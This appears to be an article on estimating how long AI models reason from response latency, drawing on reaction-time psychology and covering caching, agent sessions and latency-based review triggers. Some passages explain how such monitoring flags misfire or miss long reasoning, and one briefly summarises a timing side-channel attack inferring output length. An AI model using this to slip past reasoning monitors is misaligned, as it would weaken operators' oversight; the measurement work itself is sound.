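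Subtracting the sum of all tool-call durations can remove too much time. Two five-second searches that run side by side delay the answer by five seconds, not ten. A model may also continue to generate while a tool runs. *Scaling Graph Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that overlaps retrieval with decoding, so almost none of the retrieval time adds to the delay on its smaller datasets. If a search lasts six seconds and the model generates for four of them, the observer should subtract only two.

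Because each tool result needs its own prefill, the context-processing time of an agent's request is the sum over all its steps. Much of the context at each step may already be cached, so the observer should apply the formula to each step with that step's cached token count. Using the full prompt length every time would repeatedly subtract the time needed to process the same context.

When the provider runs the tools, customers depend on it to report how long each tool call took. Without those times, customers can set an upper limit on the reasoning time but can't separate it from the time spent on tool calls.

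### A procedure for measuring thinking time

1. Before sending the request, log the exact model version, the reasoning setting and whether the reply will stream. Note whether the stream will contain full reasoning, a summary or only the answer.

2. Start a clock immediately before sending. Epoch AI used a monotonic clock, which never jumps when the computer corrects its time of day. Log the arrival of the first token of any kind, the first answer token and the last token, along with the start and end of every tool call. Time each request separately, because the gaps between requests belong to the user. In SyFI TraceLab's logs, those gaps make up 91.6% of the length of a session.

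3. Log the numbers of input, cached, reasoning and output tokens at each step. If the provider does not report reasoning tokens, leave the field empty instead of entering zero, a distinction that *Decision Models* also makes. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests using the presence of thinking blocks to check whether Claude reasoned at all.

4. Estimate the context-processing time. If the full reasoning streams, use the time to first token. Otherwise use a fitted curve with the cached tokens taken out, or the median of several matched requests that each contain a different number near the beginning. Send the matched requests close in time to the real one, so that the servers are about equally busy.

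5. Subtract the estimate from the total response time to get the broad measure. For the narrow one, also subtract the overhead, the answer-writing time and any tool time during which the model was not generating. Do not subtract the overhead again if the estimate came from a time to first token or a matched request, since it already includes the overhead.

6. Repeat the measurement and report the median and the spread. Keep failed and timed-out requests in the log, but mark them, because the time before a failure may not include a complete stretch of reasoning. If a result is negative, check the cached token counts before discarding it.

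## What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting the context-processing time from the total response time gives a number of seconds. To conclude that the model spent those seconds reasoning, an observer needs four premises:

1. The stages of a response do not overlap in time.
2. Removing one stage leaves the others unchanged.
3. The model does no reasoning while it processes the context.
4. The model spends all the remaining time reasoning.

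If stages overlap or affect one another, the subtraction gives the wrong number of seconds. Even an accurate number may not measure reasoning, because the model may reason while it reads or do something else in the remaining time.

The broad measure violates the fourth premise because it also counts time spent on overhead, tools and writing the answer. In an example from OpenAI, a task needs 30 model requests, so one extra second on each adds 30 seconds, during which the model may do no reasoning. The narrow measure excludes these delays but still depends on the other premises.

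Psychologists have argued over similar premises since the nineteenth century, because they also time a process that they cannot observe directly.

### Donders's subtraction method

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The Speed of Mental Processes"), divided a person's response to a stimulus into twelve steps, from the effect on the sense organ to the movement of a muscle. He could not time most of these steps separately. Using the known speed of nerve signals, he worked out that forming an idea and making a decision together took less than a tenth of a second, but his data did not rule out that they took no time. An observer who knows only a model's total response time can likewise set an upper limit on its reasoning time, but no lower limit above zero.

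Donders's solution was to add a mental step to a task and measure how much longer the response took. In one set of experiments he listened for a vowel and repeated it as fast as he could, under three different instructions:

| Task | Mean time | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a vowel known in advance | 201 ms | 170.5 ms |
| Repeat one particular vowel, stay silent for the others | 237 ms | 212.6 ms |
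| Repeat whichever vowel comes | 284 ms | 237.5 ms |

To repeat one particular vowel, Donders had to recognise it but not choose a response, because he already held his mouth in position. Based on the mean times, recognition took 237 − 201 = 36 milliseconds, and the choice required to repeat any vowel took another 47. Based on the shortest times, recognition took 42 milliseconds and choice took 25. Donders averaged the two sets of results and put recognition at 39 milliseconds and choice at slightly less.

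He valued the shortest times because distraction always slows a response, but he warned against relying on them alone, since responding too early produces a falsely short time. A similar trade-off arises when an observer uses matched requests to estimate a model's reading time. Queues only add delay, so the shortest timing should be closest to the true reading time, unless that request hit the prompt cache.

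### Pure insertion

Hermann von Helmholtz had used an earlier method of this kind to estimate the speed of human nerves. He stimulated the skin at two points, one nearer the brain, and attributed the whole difference in response time to the extra length of nerve. Donders had objected that the brain might not take equally long in both cases. He compared the situation to a person who enters a room by one of two doors, does several things there and leaves by a third. The time the person spends inside will probably depend on which door they used to enter.

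The same objection applies to Donders's own method, which assumes that a researcher can add or delete a mental step without changing the others. Pachella (1973) discusses this assumption in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, using the psychologist Saul Sternberg's name for it, the assumption of pure insertion.

Pachella describes two experiments by Egeth and colleagues that tested the assumption. People classified letters either by responding to one class and ignoring the rest, or by giving a different response to each class. In a 1971 experiment, both conditions produced similar patterns of results, except that people were faster when they did not have to choose a response. In a 1972 experiment with a different letter task, the patterns differed sharply, which suggests that removing the choice had changed the other steps too. Pachella concludes that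 nobody can predict when removing a stage will have this effect, or detect the effect from a single difference between two conditions.

A series of differences can test the assumption that adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged. Sternberg had people memorise a short list of characters and then decide whether a new character was on it. If they compare the new character with each item in turn, and no comparison affects the others, every extra item should add the same amount of time, so a plot of response time against list length should be a straight line.

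Prefill time passes this check in some models and fails it in others. Epoch AI's fitted line for Claude Sonnet 5 is straight, but the one for GPT-5.6 Sol curves upwards. Leaving out the constant, that curve implies that Sol takes a total of 13.6 seconds to read two separate prompts of 425,000 tokens each, and 17.4 seconds to read one of 850,000. An observer who timed the two halves of the longer prompt separately and added the results would underestimate its reading time by almost four seconds and count those seconds as reasoning.

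Pure insertion is in one respect a safer assumption for language models than for people. A person who expects a difficult question may read a document more carefully. In most chat models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a question placed after a document cannot change how the model processes the document.

Pachella also objects that subtraction requires researchers to know the stages before they start, and that psychologists usually have little evidence for the ones they propose. This is less of a problem for language models, because engineers designed prefill and decode as separate phases, but observers still have to guess how much of decode is reasoning.

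### Overlap between requests

Within a single pass through a prompt, prefill and decode do not overlap, because the model cannot produce the first output token until the last prompt token has gone through every layer, attending to the tokens before it. Human processing stages may be less distinct. *Modern Mental Chronometry*, by Meyer, Osman and colleagues, lists the extent to which a stage produces partial output before it finishes as one of the field's key issues.

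Different users' requests do overlap. A server can interleave the prefill of one request with the decode of others, for example by cutting a long prompt into chunks and processing one chunk alongside each decoding step. This prevents a long prompt from holding up other requests, but each decoding step takes longer while the server works through the chunks.

Suppose another user's 100,000-token prompt arrives while Sol is reasoning about the observer's question. On its own, that prompt would take about 1.3 seconds to process. Interleaving it with the observer's request could add up to about that much to the measured thinking time without adding any reasoning tokens. The delay may be smaller, because decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. An observer outside the company cannot tell from a single request whether the extra time came from such a delay or from more reasoning.

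### How a long context slows the reasoning

Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) introduced the additive-factor method, which tests for separate stages without removing one. A researcher varies two factors that should affect different stages and checks whether each factor's effect on response time is the same at every level of the other. If it is, the effects are additive, which supports separate stages. If one factor changes the effect of the other, the two probably influence a stage in common.

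*The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) discusses an experiment in which people named the colour of a printed word. They were slower when the colour was less saturated or when the word named a different colour. When both were true, the two delays added together, as they should if people first identify the colour and then retrieve its name. Sternberg says this result supports separate stages but does not prove them, because some models without strict stages can also produce it.

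He also points out that a stage is a period of processing, not a piece of equipment, so two stages can use the same equipment. Prefill and decode can therefore be separate stages even though a language model uses the same weights for reading and writing.

Researchers can apply the method to language models by varying the context length and the number of reasoning tokens. If these affect separate stages, 1,500 extra reasoning tokens should take equally long after a short prompt and a long one. In a model with full attention, they probably take longer after the long prompt, because the chip rereads the key-value cache for every token it generates, and a longer prompt makes the cache larger.

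At Arif and colleagues' figure of 328 kilobytes per token, the store for a 100,000-token context takes up about 33 gigabytes. The weights of the same 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If memory traffic alone sets the speed, each of a lone user's tokens takes roughly 23% longer than with a very short context.

The next table applies this slowdown to a model that generates 100 tokens per second after a short prompt. *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter post about GPT-5.6, gives roughly that speed for the fast version of Codex. The 1.3-second reading time for the long prompt comes from Sol's curve, and the table ignores overhead.

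| | 500 reasoning tokens | 2,000 reasoning tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 5.0 s | 20.0 s | 15.0 s |
| 100,000-token prompt, no slowdown | 6.3 s | 21.3 s | 15.0 s |
| 100,000-token prompt, 23% slowdown | 7.4 s | 25.9 s | 18.5 s |

The effects of context and reasoning would add up exactly if there were no slowdown. Because of the slowdown, subtracting 1.3 seconds of reading time from the 25.9-second latency leaves 24.6 seconds instead of 20. The model therefore appears to reason for almost a quarter longer, although it generates the same number of tokens.

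The size of this error depends on the model and on how busy the server is. If only one layer in four used full attention, the slowdown would be about 6% instead of 23%. If eight users with equally long contexts shared each pass over the weights, the chips would read about 400 gigabytes per step instead of 140, which could make each token take almost three times as long. An observer correcting for context length would therefore have to adjust the time per reasoning token as well as subtract the reading time.

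### Reasoning in the wrong stage

Some models of human choice split reaction time into decision time, in which a person weighs the evidence for each response, and non-decision time, which covers perceiving the stimulus and making the movement to respond. Researchers estimate both from the spread of response times and the rate of errors. More non-decision time delays all responses equally, while a harder decision mainly delays the slow ones. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of non-decision time is the time spent on overhead, prefill and writing the answer.

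This split works only if people finish deciding before they start to move. The psychologist Arthur Jensen tried to measure the two periods separately with a device now called the Jensen box. It has a home button surrounded by a semicircle of eight more buttons, each with a light above it. A person holds down the home button until one of the lights comes on, then lets go and presses the button below that light. The time from the light coming on to the person letting go was meant to measure deciding, and the time from letting go to pressing the second button, movement.

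People can let go of the home button as soon as any light comes on and work out which one it was while their hand is moving. The recorded decision time is then too short and the movement time too long, although the total is correct. Masking the light can prevent this.

A language model can likewise start its visible answer before it has finished working on the problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace. Arthur told it to think step by step and counted all its output tokens as reasoning. The narrow measure would subtract the time spent on those tokens as answer writing, leaving a thinking time of about zero. The broad measure would include that time, but also the time spent on any text that only presented the result.

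Comparing requests with reasoning on and off has the same problem. Suppose a model with reasoning on generates 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 50-token answer, which takes 20.5 seconds at 100 tokens per second. With reasoning off, it works through the problem in a 600-token answer, which takes 6 seconds. The difference is 14.5 seconds, but the model spent 20 seconds generating reasoning tokens. Asking for a one-word answer in both cases would leave no room to work through the problem in the answer, much as masking the light stops people from deciding while they move.

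The model also works on the problem during prefill. The prompt goes through the same layers that later process the reasoning tokens, and the last step of prefill produces the first output token. If the whole answer is one token, the model has computed it without a chain of thought, and subtracting the reading time leaves almost no time to count as reasoning.

### More arithmetic in less time

Suppose Sol receives a 100,000-token prompt and generates 2,000 reasoning tokens. The model multiplies each prompt token by the same number of weights as each reasoning token, so prefill requires 50 times as many of these multiplications as the reasoning. Attention reduces the ratio because the reasoning tokens come last and attend to more earlier tokens. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, counting the operations for both the weights and attention gives a ratio of about 33.

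The reasoning still takes much longer than reading the prompt, because decode cannot process tokens in parallel as prefill does. Sol's curve gives 1.85 seconds for a prompt of this length, of which 0.59 seconds is the constant and 1.26 seconds is reading. At 100 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 20 seconds, about 16 times as long as the reading.

Subtracting the reading time therefore removes about 6% of the combined reading and reasoning time, but 97% to 98% of the arithmetic, so "compute time" is a misleading name for what remains. Most of that time goes on steps the model must perform one after another. An observer may have good reason to measure these steps, since each reasoning token can build on earlier ones, whereas prefill takes the prompt through the layers only once.

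The number of seconds also depends on the hardware. According to *The Sol Also Rises*, OpenAI plans to offer Sol at 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. At that speed, the same 2,000 tokens would take 2.7 seconds.

### Regression instead of subtraction

A researcher can use regression to correct for reading time without measuring it separately. The researcher collects response times for many items of different lengths, estimates how time depends on length, and examines how far each item's time lies above or below the trend.

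Arthur did this with 120 people, who each solved 40 problems from a set of 160. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a short story, and participants chose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends, "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The correct explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

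Longer problems took longer to answer. The correlation between length and reaction time was 0.669, so length alone can account for about 45% of the variation in reaction time between problems. Arthur wanted to know whether people also took longer on the problems for which AI models generated more reasoning tokens. A simple correlation between reaction time and token count could have been misleading, because a longer problem might increase both.

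He therefore fitted one line to predict people's reaction time from problem length and another to predict a model's reasoning tokens from problem length. He then correlated the variation that the two lines left unexplained. Across the seven reasoning models, these partial correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. A relationship therefore remains once length is taken into account, but researchers disagree about whether it shows that people and models share a kind of effort.

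Part of the remaining variation is noise. Arthur estimated how consistent the human times were by comparing random halves of the participants. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts explained 35% of the variation that any predictor could have explained given that consistency. Model output is also noisy. Averaging GPT-OSS-20B's token counts over 25 runs, at a setting that makes its output more random, raised its partial correlation from 0.41 to about 0.55. An observer who measures latency should likewise send each prompt several times.

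Arthur compared people's times with models' token counts and did not time the models. An observer could apply the same method to a model's response times, predicting the total time from the number of uncached prompt tokens, the square of that number, the length of the answer and the time spent on tools. This requires no matched requests, and it estimates how fast the model reads the prompt under the same conditions as the requests of interest.

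A regression residual shows whether a request took unusually long for its length, but not how many seconds the model spent reasoning. If a model reasons for 20 seconds on every request, the trend line includes all 20 seconds and every request looks average. To say how long the model reasoned, the observer still needs an estimate of the reading time.

Regressing latency on prompt length can also remove real reasoning time when longer prompts contain harder problems. Suppose Sol reasons for 5 seconds about contracts of 50,000 tokens and for 15 seconds about contracts of 150,000. The longer contracts also take about 1.4 seconds more to read. The regression attributes the whole 11.4-second difference to length and shows no difference in reasoning, although the reasoning time has tripled. Subtracting an accurate reading time gives the correct 5 and 15 seconds. Epoch AI's curve is also a regression,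 but it avoids this problem because Epoch AI fitted it to requests with reasoning switched off.

Arthur used logarithms of the times and token counts, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Raw seconds are better for separating stages, because the durations of successive stages add up in seconds but not in logarithms. Pachella warns that transforming a measure can create or remove interactions between factors. If reading always adds 1.3 seconds, it lengthens a 5-second response by 26% and a 20-second response by 6.5%. On a logarithmic scale, reading then appears to interact with the factor that makes one response longer than the other, even though it adds the same time to both.

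## How long contexts set off false triggers

A trigger is a rule that takes effect when a measured time passes a threshold. A timeout cancels a request that has taken too long. A cost alarm warns that a request may be getting expensive, and a review flag marks a request for a person to check when the model seems to have reasoned for an unusually long time.

Some latency triggers should count the time spent on a long prompt. A timeout meant to spare users long waits should act on total response time, because users wait while the model processes the prompt too. A cost alarm may also be correct to fire on a long prompt, because long prompts cost money. But when a trigger is meant to catch long reasoning, an alarm caused by a long prompt is a false trigger, because the model did not reason for unusually long.

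### Triggers in use

Some timeouts run in a gateway, which is software that forwards an application's requests to one of several model providers. Vercel's *Provider Timeouts* gives an example for GPT-5.6 Sol with a limit of 15 seconds. If OpenAI has not started to respond by then, the gateway aborts the request and tries the next provider. The first token cancels the timer, even if it is a reasoning token. Cloudflare's *Request timeouts and retries with AI Gateway* (2025) describes a similar timeout, with an example of 5 seconds.

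A long prompt can exceed these limits by itself. Sol with reasoning off takes 5 seconds to start answering a new prompt of about 300,000 tokens and 15 seconds for one of about 745,000, according to Epoch AI's curve. Vercel also shows a 10-second limit for Claude Opus 5, which accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. A new prompt of 385,000 tokens would exceed that limit about half the time, according to Epoch AI's line for that model. The gateway would then send the prompt to another provider, which would have to read it from the beginning.

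LiteLLM, another gateway, can alert a person instead of stopping the request. LiteLLM's *Alerting / Webhooks* includes a sample configuration that sends a Slack message when a response takes more than 300 seconds. Of these rules, this is the closest to a review flag, but slowness from any cause can trigger it.

Programs written in Python can call Claude through a library described in Anthropic's *Python SDK*. By default, a request times out after 10 minutes. The library also refuses to send a request without streaming if it expects the reply to take longer than that. A copy of the code in Supermodel's *_calculate_nonstreaming_timeout()* shows how it calculates the expected time:

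expected seconds = 3,600 × maximum output tokens / 128,000

This allows about 28 milliseconds per output token, so the library rejects any limit above about 21,300 tokens. The formula does not include prompt length, so a request with a novel attached gets the same expected time as a one-line request with the same output limit.

Developers also use timeouts to control costs, though a timeout doesn't always limit what a customer pays. *The p99 of Thought*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, calls a timeout the only hard limit on the cost of a single reasoning request, and warns that raising it from 30 seconds to 180 lets a runaway request cost six times as much. But some providers can't cancel a stream, so, as Vercel warns, a customer may still pay for a request that timed out. Developers can also cap output tokens directly, and LiteLLM offers spending alerts, which work better as a cost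 alarm than a time limit does.

None of these rules subtracts the context-processing time before applying its threshold.

### A 15-second limit on Sol

Suppose an observer tries to detect long reasoning by GPT-5.6 Sol by setting a 15-second limit on total response time. One request has a new prompt of 850,000 tokens and gets a one-word answer with no reasoning. Another has a new prompt of 50,000 tokens and gets an equally short answer after 12 seconds of reasoning. The times below come from Epoch AI's curve and exclude the fraction of a second spent writing the answer.

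| | 850,000 tokens, no reasoning | 50,000 tokens, 12 s of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Context processing | 17.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Reasoning | 0 s | 12.0 s |
| Total response time | 18.0 s | 13.2 s |
| 15 s limit on total time | fires | does not fire |
| Broad thinking time | 0.6 s | 12.6 s |
| 10 s limit on thinking time | does not fire | fires |

The limit on total time gets both requests wrong, and a 10-second limit on thinking time gets both right. Lowering the limit on total time to 13 seconds would catch the request with 12 seconds of reasoning, but it would also fire on prompts with no reasoning once they reached about 669,000 tokens, instead of 745,000.

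Under a fixed limit on total time, longer prompts leave less time for reasoning. With a 15-second limit, Sol can reason for 13.8 seconds after a 50,000-token prompt without setting off the trigger, 10.9 seconds after 250,000 tokens, and 6.0 seconds after 500,000.

In *Performance and latency*, Microsoft offers Azure customers a different correction for prompt length, which divides the time to the first byte of the response by the number of prompt tokens. If Sol's reasoning is hidden, this gives 0.02 milliseconds per token for the 850,000-token prompt and 0.26 for the prompt with 12 seconds of reasoning, which ranks them correctly. But if Sol's curve holds for very short prompts, a 1,000-token prompt with no reasoning would score about 0.6, higher than either, because the constant 0.6 seconds of overhead is divided by so few tokens. Microsoft recommends the metric only for comparing prompts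 of different sizes and warns against using it to diagnose absolute latency.

### How many alarms are right

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on monitoring online services, includes precision and recall among its criteria for evaluating alerts. Precision is the proportion of detected events that were significant, and recall is the proportion of significant events that the alert detected. For a reasoning trigger, the significant events are requests with unusually long reasoning.

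The following numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 involve long reasoning and 400 are slow only because their prompts are long. The raw rule fires on all 450. The corrected rule still fires on the 50 but cuts the false alarms from 400 to 20.

| | Total response time | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms with long reasoning | 50 | 50 |
| Alarms caused by long prompts | 400 | 20 |
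| All alarms | 450 | 70 |
| Precision | 11% | 71% |

The raw rule misfires on only 4% of requests without long reasoning, but 89% of its alarms are false because those requests outnumber the ones with long reasoning by about 200 to one. If long reasoning were rarer, at 5 requests in 10,000, the correction would raise precision from 1% to only 20%, or four false alarms for each real one.

This example optimistically assumes that both rules have perfect recall. If errors in the correction hid 5 of the 50 requests with long reasoning, precision would fall only from 71% to 69%, while recall would fall from 100% to 90%. A reviewer who checks only the alarms would not notice the loss. To measure recall, the observer also has to check a sample of requests that did not set off an alarm, for example by looking up their reasoning token counts.

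According to LiteLLM, alerts about slow or hanging requests can produce hundreds of duplicate messages a day. Its digest groups alerts by type, model and provider address and sends one message per group. This reduces the number of messages but not the proportion that are false. The digest keeps only the first message and a count, so it could omit the alert for a request with long reasoning if the first alert in the group came from a request that merely had a long prompt.

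### Wrong assumptions about the cache

The correction can hide long reasoning if the observer assumes the model read the whole prompt when most of it was cached. Suppose Sol receives the 850,000-token prompt again with the last 10,000 tokens changed, reads only those tokens, and reasons for 15 seconds. If we ignore the time to load the cache, reading takes about 0.3 seconds and the total is 15.9 seconds. An observer who subtracts the uncached estimate of 17.4 seconds gets a thinking time of −1.5 seconds, so the 10-second trigger does not fire. Sol would have to reason for about 26 seconds to set off the trigger.

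When caching saves less time, the error is harder to notice. If it cut the time to first token by 67%, as in OpenAI's test of long prompts, the total would be 20.9 seconds and the estimated thinking time 3.6 seconds. An observer would know that a negative estimate is wrong, but 3.6 seconds looks like an ordinary request.

The opposite mistake causes false triggers. If the server has to reread 840,000 tokens, a request takes 18.0 seconds even without reasoning. An observer who assumes the tokens were cached subtracts only 0.3 seconds and mistakes the remaining 17.7 seconds for reasoning.

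Cache misses are common enough to matter. OpenAI may send some requests to machines that do not hold the stored result when traffic exceeds about 15 requests per minute. OpenAI gives the example of a coding customer whose hit rate rose from 60% to 87% after it improved the routing of its requests, which still left 13% as misses.

The rules for matching also differ between models. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, reports that GPT-5.6 missed the cache when a new question followed a fixed context, although the same requests hit the cache on GPT-5.5. This may be because GPT-5.6 by default stores the prompt up to the end of the latest eligible message, while GPT-5.5 stores it at intervals of 2,048 tokens. If the context and the question are in the same message, GPT-5.6's stored entry includes the old question, so a prompt with a new question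 can't match it. An observer who assumed that GPT-5.6 caches prompts as GPT-5.5 does would then subtract too little prompt-processing time from the latency.

The reported number of cached tokens is a better guide to cache reuse than the observer's expectations, but it isn't a guarantee. When a cache hit is uncertain, the observer can calculate thinking time with and without caching. If the 850,000-token request takes 30 seconds, thinking time is 12.6 seconds without caching and 29.7 seconds with it, so a 10-second trigger should fire in either case. If the request takes 20 seconds, thinking time is 2.6 seconds without caching and 19.7 seconds with it, so the request needs another check, such as its reasoning token count, before it is treated as long reasoning.

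### Other causes of false alarms

Even with a perfect estimate of reading time, the broad measure still includes other delays. Tool calls and long answers can each add more time than the reasoning, as the 2,000-token answer did in the contract example. Microsoft similarly notes that a total time of five seconds for 2,000 output tokens is very different from five seconds for 50. A trigger on the narrow measure avoids these false alarms if the observer can time the tools and the answer.

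Retries are easy to miss because they can happen inside the library that sends the request. Anthropic's library retries a timed-out request twice by default. If a developer sets the timeout to 20 seconds, and the first two attempts time out before the third succeeds in 3 seconds, the whole call takes at least 43 seconds. The model may have been reasoning during the abandoned attempts, but the total can't show how much. Switching off automatic retries and timing each attempt separately solves the problem.

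Queues can make many requests slow at once. tianpan.co's *Diurnal Latency* describes a workload that takes 4 seconds at 4 a.m. and 9 seconds at 10 a.m., when more customers share the servers. The post gives no source for those times, so they are better read as an illustration than as a measurement. With a delay of that size, an observer who calibrated the reading time at night would count an extra 5 seconds as thinking on every morning request. Grouping latencies by hour of day, as the post advises, would reveal the pattern, and the observer could then calibrate separately for busy and quiet hours.

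### Allowing for noise

Random delays make some requests near the limit fire when they should not. To reduce these false triggers, an observer can add a margin to the limit:

threshold = longest acceptable reasoning time + margin

The margin depends on how much the timings scatter and on how many false alarms the observer will accept. In the distributions Epoch AI fitted, 99% of errors fall below 3.75 times the scale, or about 1.1 seconds for Sol and 5.6 seconds for Claude Opus 5. With a margin of that size, at most 1% of requests within the reasoning-time limit set off a false alarm. If that limit is 10 seconds, the threshold is 11.1 seconds for Sol and 15.6 for Opus 5.

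The table gives the probability of an alarm with and without the margin. These probabilities are for an observer who subtracts the whole value of the curve, including its constant, and has removed the time spent on tools and on writing the answer.

| Model and threshold | 9 s of reasoning | 13 s of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, 10 s | 1% | over 99% |
| Sol, 11.1 s | 0.1% | over 99% |
| Opus 5, 10 s | 27% | 94% |
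| Opus 5, 15.6 s | 0.6% | 8% |

Sol's timings scatter so little that adding the margin causes almost no missed detections. For Opus 5, the margin removes nearly all the false alarms at 9 seconds, but the trigger then misses most requests with 13 seconds of reasoning. Opus 5's endpoint is so noisy that no threshold avoids both errors. An observer could safely use the margin to detect reasoning of a minute or more, but would need less noisy measurements to tell 9 seconds from 13.

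Repeating the request and taking the median reduces the noise, but that isn't possible when a trigger has to act on a single live request. The margins above are also probably too small for everyday use, because they rest on short sessions and symmetric errors and leave out variation in how fast the model generates its reasoning. An observer could instead set the margin from the slowest 1% of a large set of calibration requests, but this takes far more than the 30 requests that Epoch AI sent to Sol.

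### Growing agent sessions

In an agent session, the context usually grows with every turn as messages and tool results accumulate. A latency limit that works at the start can therefore trigger falsely later in the session, even if the model reasons for the same amount of time on each turn.

Suppose Sol's context grows by 10,000 tokens per turn and the model reasons for 8 seconds each time. The table gives the response time for each turn, excluding tools, answer writing and cache loading.

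| Turn | Context | Nothing cached | All but the newest 10,000 tokens cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 tokens | 9.9 s | 8.7 s |
| 25 | 250,000 tokens | 12.1 s | 8.8 s |
| 41 | 410,000 tokens | 15.1 s | 8.8 s |
| 75 | 750,000 tokens | 23.1 s | 8.9 s |

Without caching, a 15-second limit on total time fires on turn 41 and every turn after it. Caching almost eliminates this drift in latency. OpenAI says caching keeps latency roughly proportional to the length of the output instead of the length of the conversation.

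If a cache miss forces the server to read the full history again on turn 60, the total response time jumps from about 9 seconds to 19, and the trigger fires on that turn alone. OpenAI sets a default minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes for GPT-5.6, so a miss may occur when a user returns after a longer break. The agent's software can also cause a miss by rewriting an early part of the history.

Many agents limit context growth through compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a shorter version. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's coding agent Codex by default compacts the context before it reaches 272,000 tokens. At that length, an uncached turn with 8 seconds of reasoning would take 12.5 seconds, which would not set off the 15-second trigger. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, supports a million tokens by default with Claude 5 models. On Opus 5's line, uncached turns with 8 seconds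 of reasoning would typically pass 15 seconds at about 250,000 tokens, so the trigger would keep firing for the remaining three-quarters of the context window.

A limit on thinking time removes most of this drift if the observer uses the cached token count for each turn. Some drift remains because the model also generates each reasoning token more slowly in a longer context. If Sol slowed by 23% per 100,000 tokens, like the 70-billion-weight model with a single user, the 8 seconds of reasoning would take 10 seconds at about 107,000 tokens, and even a corrected 10-second limit would start to trigger falsely.

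## Whether seconds track the number of tokens generated

Context length is only one of the things that change how long a model takes to generate a token. An observer who wants to turn thinking time into a number of tokens has to know the time per token:

tokens generated ≈ thinking time / seconds per token

If the measured thinking time includes time spent writing the answer, a token count estimated from it will include the answer's tokens too. On a machine that runs one model for one user, the time per token is almost constant. In a commercial service, it depends on the chip, the model, other customers' requests and the decoding method, most of which an outside observer can't see.

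### One model on one machine

The best evidence that time tracks tokens comes from Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*. They ran three reasoning models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights, on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices that work without a data centre. Each model handled one request at a time.

Kubwimana and Huang assumed that each output token takes a fixed time n, plus a very small time m for every token already in the context. Generating O output tokens after a prompt of I tokens then takes

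decode time = nO + m(IO + O(O − 1)/2)

The first term is proportional to the number of output tokens, and the second accounts for the slowdown as the context grows. For the largest model, the first term's coefficient, n, is 0.187 seconds, and the second's, m, is about a millionth of a second. If the model generates 1,000 tokens after a 200-token prompt, the first term is 187 seconds and the second is 0.8 seconds.

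They fitted this formula to 100 multiple-choice questions and used it to predict the times for 50 others. The predicted decode times were off by an average of 0.53% for the largest model, equivalent to about five tokens in a thousand, and by 0.42% and 0.45% for the two smaller models.

Their predictions of prefill time were much less accurate, with average errors ranging from 7.59% for the largest model to 13.39% for the middle one. Prefill time on this chip rises in steps because the chip processes tokens in fixed-size blocks and pads the last one. The error hardly matters for short questions. The largest model reads a 200-token prompt in about 0.4 seconds, and 7.59% of that is less than the time it needs to write one token. For a 4,000-token prompt, the formula gives 23 seconds, and the same percentage error would equal the time needed to write about nine tokens.

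The relationship also holds in a system that engineers use at work. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about railway specifications, using a small model on the company's own hardware. It looks up passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. The researchers put 68 questions to two versions, one with an ordinary prompt and one told to think step by step. In both, response time rose linearly with the number of output tokens and had no significant correlation with the number of input tokens.

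Reading the prompt may still have taken time, even though latency did not correlate with the number of input tokens. The assistant usually retrieved three passages per question, so the prompts may have been too similar in length for a difference to show.

With the step-by-step prompt, response time rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens. With the ordinary prompt, a few requests took a long time despite producing few tokens. Russo and colleagues suggest that the model had understood these questions poorly and processed them inefficiently. But an ordinary decoding step takes the same computation whether or not the model has understood the question, so a delay elsewhere in the system is at least as likely. Estimating token counts from the times of these requests would have given figures that were far too high.

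Even where response time closely tracks total output, it may be a poor indicator of whether the model reasoned. Step-by-step thinking raised the assistant's mean response time only from 15.3 to 17.5 seconds. With or without it, response times had a standard deviation of 7 to 10 seconds, partly because some answers were much longer than others. An observer could not have told from a single response time whether the assistant had used step-by-step thinking.

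Zhang and colleagues nevertheless showed that an attacker can estimate the number of output tokens from total response time, according to a summary in *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025). The attacker can use that estimate to infer, for example, which language a model is translating into, because the same text typically takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

### The time per token in a commercial service

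A provider's chip usually serves several users at once, which slows down each of them. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the effect on an Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip, running a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B. Each user had a context of about 16,000 tokens. A lone user received a token every 2.15 milliseconds, while each of sixteen users received one every 6.35 milliseconds. Their measurements closely follow a straight line:

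milliseconds per token ≈ 1.8 + 0.28 × number of users

The chip spends most of the 0.28 milliseconds reading one more user's key-value store. An observer who measured the time per token on an idle chip and then timed a request to a chip with sixteen users would overestimate the number of tokens threefold.

Smaller models generate tokens faster, but not always in proportion to their size. Manohararajah and Thangarasa also timed seven models on the B300 with a single user. The largest had sixteen times as many weights as the smallest but took only about three times as long per token. Every token took at least 1.1 milliseconds, however small the model. They attribute this minimum to the layers of software and general-purpose hardware between the model and the chip's arithmetic units.

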